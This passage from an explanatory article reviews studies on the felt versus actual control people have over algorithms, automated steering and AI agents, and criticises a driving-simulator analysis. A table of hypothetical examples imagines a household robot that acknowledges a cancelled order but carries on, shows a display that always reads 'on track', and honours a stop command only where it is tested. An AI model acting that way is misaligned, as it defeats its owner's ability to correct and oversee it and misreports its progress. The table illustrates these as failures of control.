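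In follow-up experiments with Twitter users, people who had a slider but never touched it tended to report more control than people without one, but they weren't more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a rating of "I felt in control" can mean either that one *could* change the feed or that one *had* changed it.

Fake feedback can be as convincing as real feedback when people have no easy way to check it. In *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025), people given sham feedback felt about as much control over their brain activity as people given genuine feedback. The data favoured no difference by nearly four to one. This comparison doesn't show how much control the genuine feedback gave people.

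### Drivers who reacted late and felt in control

The illusion of control does little harm with a Twitter feed but could be fatal in a car. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 drivers overtake traffic in a simulator. The car kept a fixed speed, and an automated system helped steer in one of two ways. In *shared control*, the driver and the system acted on the steering wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the system steered until the driver applied enough force to take over, and gradually resumed after the driver let go.

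Each driver completed four trials in each mode. In every trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to prevent a crash. Drivers then rated from 1 to 10 whether they had had enough control.

George and colleagues found that slower reactions went with higher ratings of felt control (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what they expected. Yet drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster in shared control than in traded control, and also felt more in control in the shared condition. How narrowly they avoided the motorcyclist had no detectable link with how much control they felt.

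One possible explanation is complacency, since drivers who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues say the comparison between modes contradicts this, because shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. But their analysis of reaction times and ratings already accounted for the mode, so it compared trials within the same mode. The pattern within each mode can be the opposite of the pattern between modes, as these invented numbers show.

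| | Reaction time | Rating of control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared control, fast reaction | 0.5 s | 7 |
| Shared control, slow reaction | 0.8 s | 8 |
| Traded control, fast reaction | 1.2 s | 5 |
| Traded control, slow reaction | 1.5 s | 6 |

In this example, slower reactions go with higher ratings within each mode, as expected if drivers become complacent. Overall, though, reactions are faster and ratings higher with shared control, possibly because it keeps drivers involved in the steering. The researchers also detected reactions using different signals in the two modes, which may explain some of the gap in reaction times.

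Complacency is therefore still possible, but the study can't confirm it. Drivers gave their ratings after each trial, so nobody knows how much control they felt just before the failure. Asking them at that point would be a better test, though the question might make them more alert.

George and colleagues also suggest that drivers who react late have to make larger corrections, which may make them feel more in control. The evidence for this is mixed. The greatest force that drivers applied to the wheel was not detectably related to their ratings of control (β = 0.04, p = 0.67). Drivers reported less control the further the car strayed from the system's planned path (β = −0.19, p = 0.02). In shared control, however, they felt more in control when they and the system pushed against each other more (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). All these measures cover a whole trial of about 100 seconds, so none isolates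 the swerve that saved the motorcyclist.

The link with reaction time may also be due to chance. The researchers tested 15 expected links between behaviour and ratings, and a strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. The study is stronger evidence that ratings can fail to match performance than that feeling in control makes drivers react more slowly.

### What actual control requires

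George and colleagues warn that drivers may feel in control when they have little ability or authority to change what happens. To find out whether someone is in control, a researcher has to look at what that person can do.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, and neither does success by luck. This definition is broader than ΔP, which describes how one action affects one event. The table applies the paper's four conditions to a household robot.

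| Condition | What it means for the robot's owner | How the owner could be fooled |
|---|---|---|
| The person can set and change goals | The owner can cancel the cup and ask for soup | The robot says "OK" but carries on with the old order |
| There is a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | The owner can see a mistake and respond in time | The display always reads "on track" |
| The person and their tools can cope with what may go wrong | The stop command works in every room | The command works in the living room, where the owner tests it, but not in the kitchen |
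| The parts of the system serve the person's goals | The robot's route planner avoids the sleeping baby | The planner takes the fastest route, and the baby has slept through it so far |

The drivers in the simulator only partly met these conditions. They could intervene by steering but not by braking, and they had no warning that the system had failed. The system's planned path also conflicted with their goal of avoiding the motorcyclist.

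Whether someone is in control also depends on the goal. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that controls whether parcels arrive on time without controlling how each driver turns the wheel. Similarly, someone could let an AI agent handle the details of booking a trip and still be in control of the trip. By contrast, a user might approve every click and still end up in the wrong city.

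A driver who is free to choose the route can get around a closed road, but can also take a detour that the company doesn't want. Chin and colleagues argue that tighter rules help keep a subordinate's goals in line with the organisation's, but often leave the subordinate less able to deal with surprises. A user who restricts an AI agent to feel safer may therefore lose some control over the result.

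### Should designers aim for the feeling?

When the stakes are low, comfort is a reasonable argument for placebo controls. A lift button that does nothing may make waiting more pleasant and harms nobody. Hsu and colleagues describe "benevolent deception", which users would want, as players might want a fake power-up that makes a game more fun. But the small effect of their slider suggests placebo controls may not provide much comfort, and users who discover the trick may stop trusting controls that do work.

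People can also be satisfied without feeling much control. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 153 chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 on average and their perceived control at 3.33, and the two were only moderately correlated (0.32). Designers may not need to create an illusion of control to satisfy users, although the research on adjustable algorithms suggests that people value having some influence.

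Safety could be a stronger reason. People who only monitor an automated system can lose track of what it is doing and struggle to take over when it fails. Nakashima and Kumada argue that maintaining people's sense of agency could keep them involved. Their experiments didn't test this, because participants never had to take over from a failing system. They also note that the flash can't help someone who only watches, because it appears only when the person acts.

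Shared control in the driving study is more promising, since drivers felt more in control and reacted faster. But they also took part in the steering continuously, and their faster reactions may have come from that rather than from the feeling. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could add a flash to an automated steering system for half of the drivers, without changing what they can do, and then make the system fail. The drivers with the flash should react sooner if the feeling prepares people to step in, and later if it makes them complacent.

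The main argument against creating a feeling of control is that it can falsely reassure people. Even real control can encourage people to take more risks. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) describes an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which people revealed more sensitive information when they could decide which of their answers would be published. A fake privacy setting could have the same effect without offering any protection. Hsu and colleagues give an example from Facebook, where a "Friends Only" setting still let the company share data with apps that those friends used.

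In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 34% of participants doubted that privacy controls in AI chatbots would work as promised. Forty participants said such controls would make them more open but also doubted that the controls would protect them. Users like these need a way to check that a setting works, rather than a more persuasive button.

Designers who create a feeling of control may also shift responsibility onto users. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from generative AI, 21 participants described being in control of their conversations. Many thought this made users mainly responsible for bad outcomes. People who believe this may blame themselves for harmful advice they had little power to prevent, much as the people with random feed settings did for disappointing posts.

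The drivers in the simulator likewise felt responsible in both modes, after the researchers had told them that they had to intervene. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided. Their study is based on the theory of meaningful human control, in which responsibility requires a person who accepts it and has the ability and authority to control the outcome. A flash or a placebo button can make a driver more willing to accept the blame for a crash without giving them time to prevent it.
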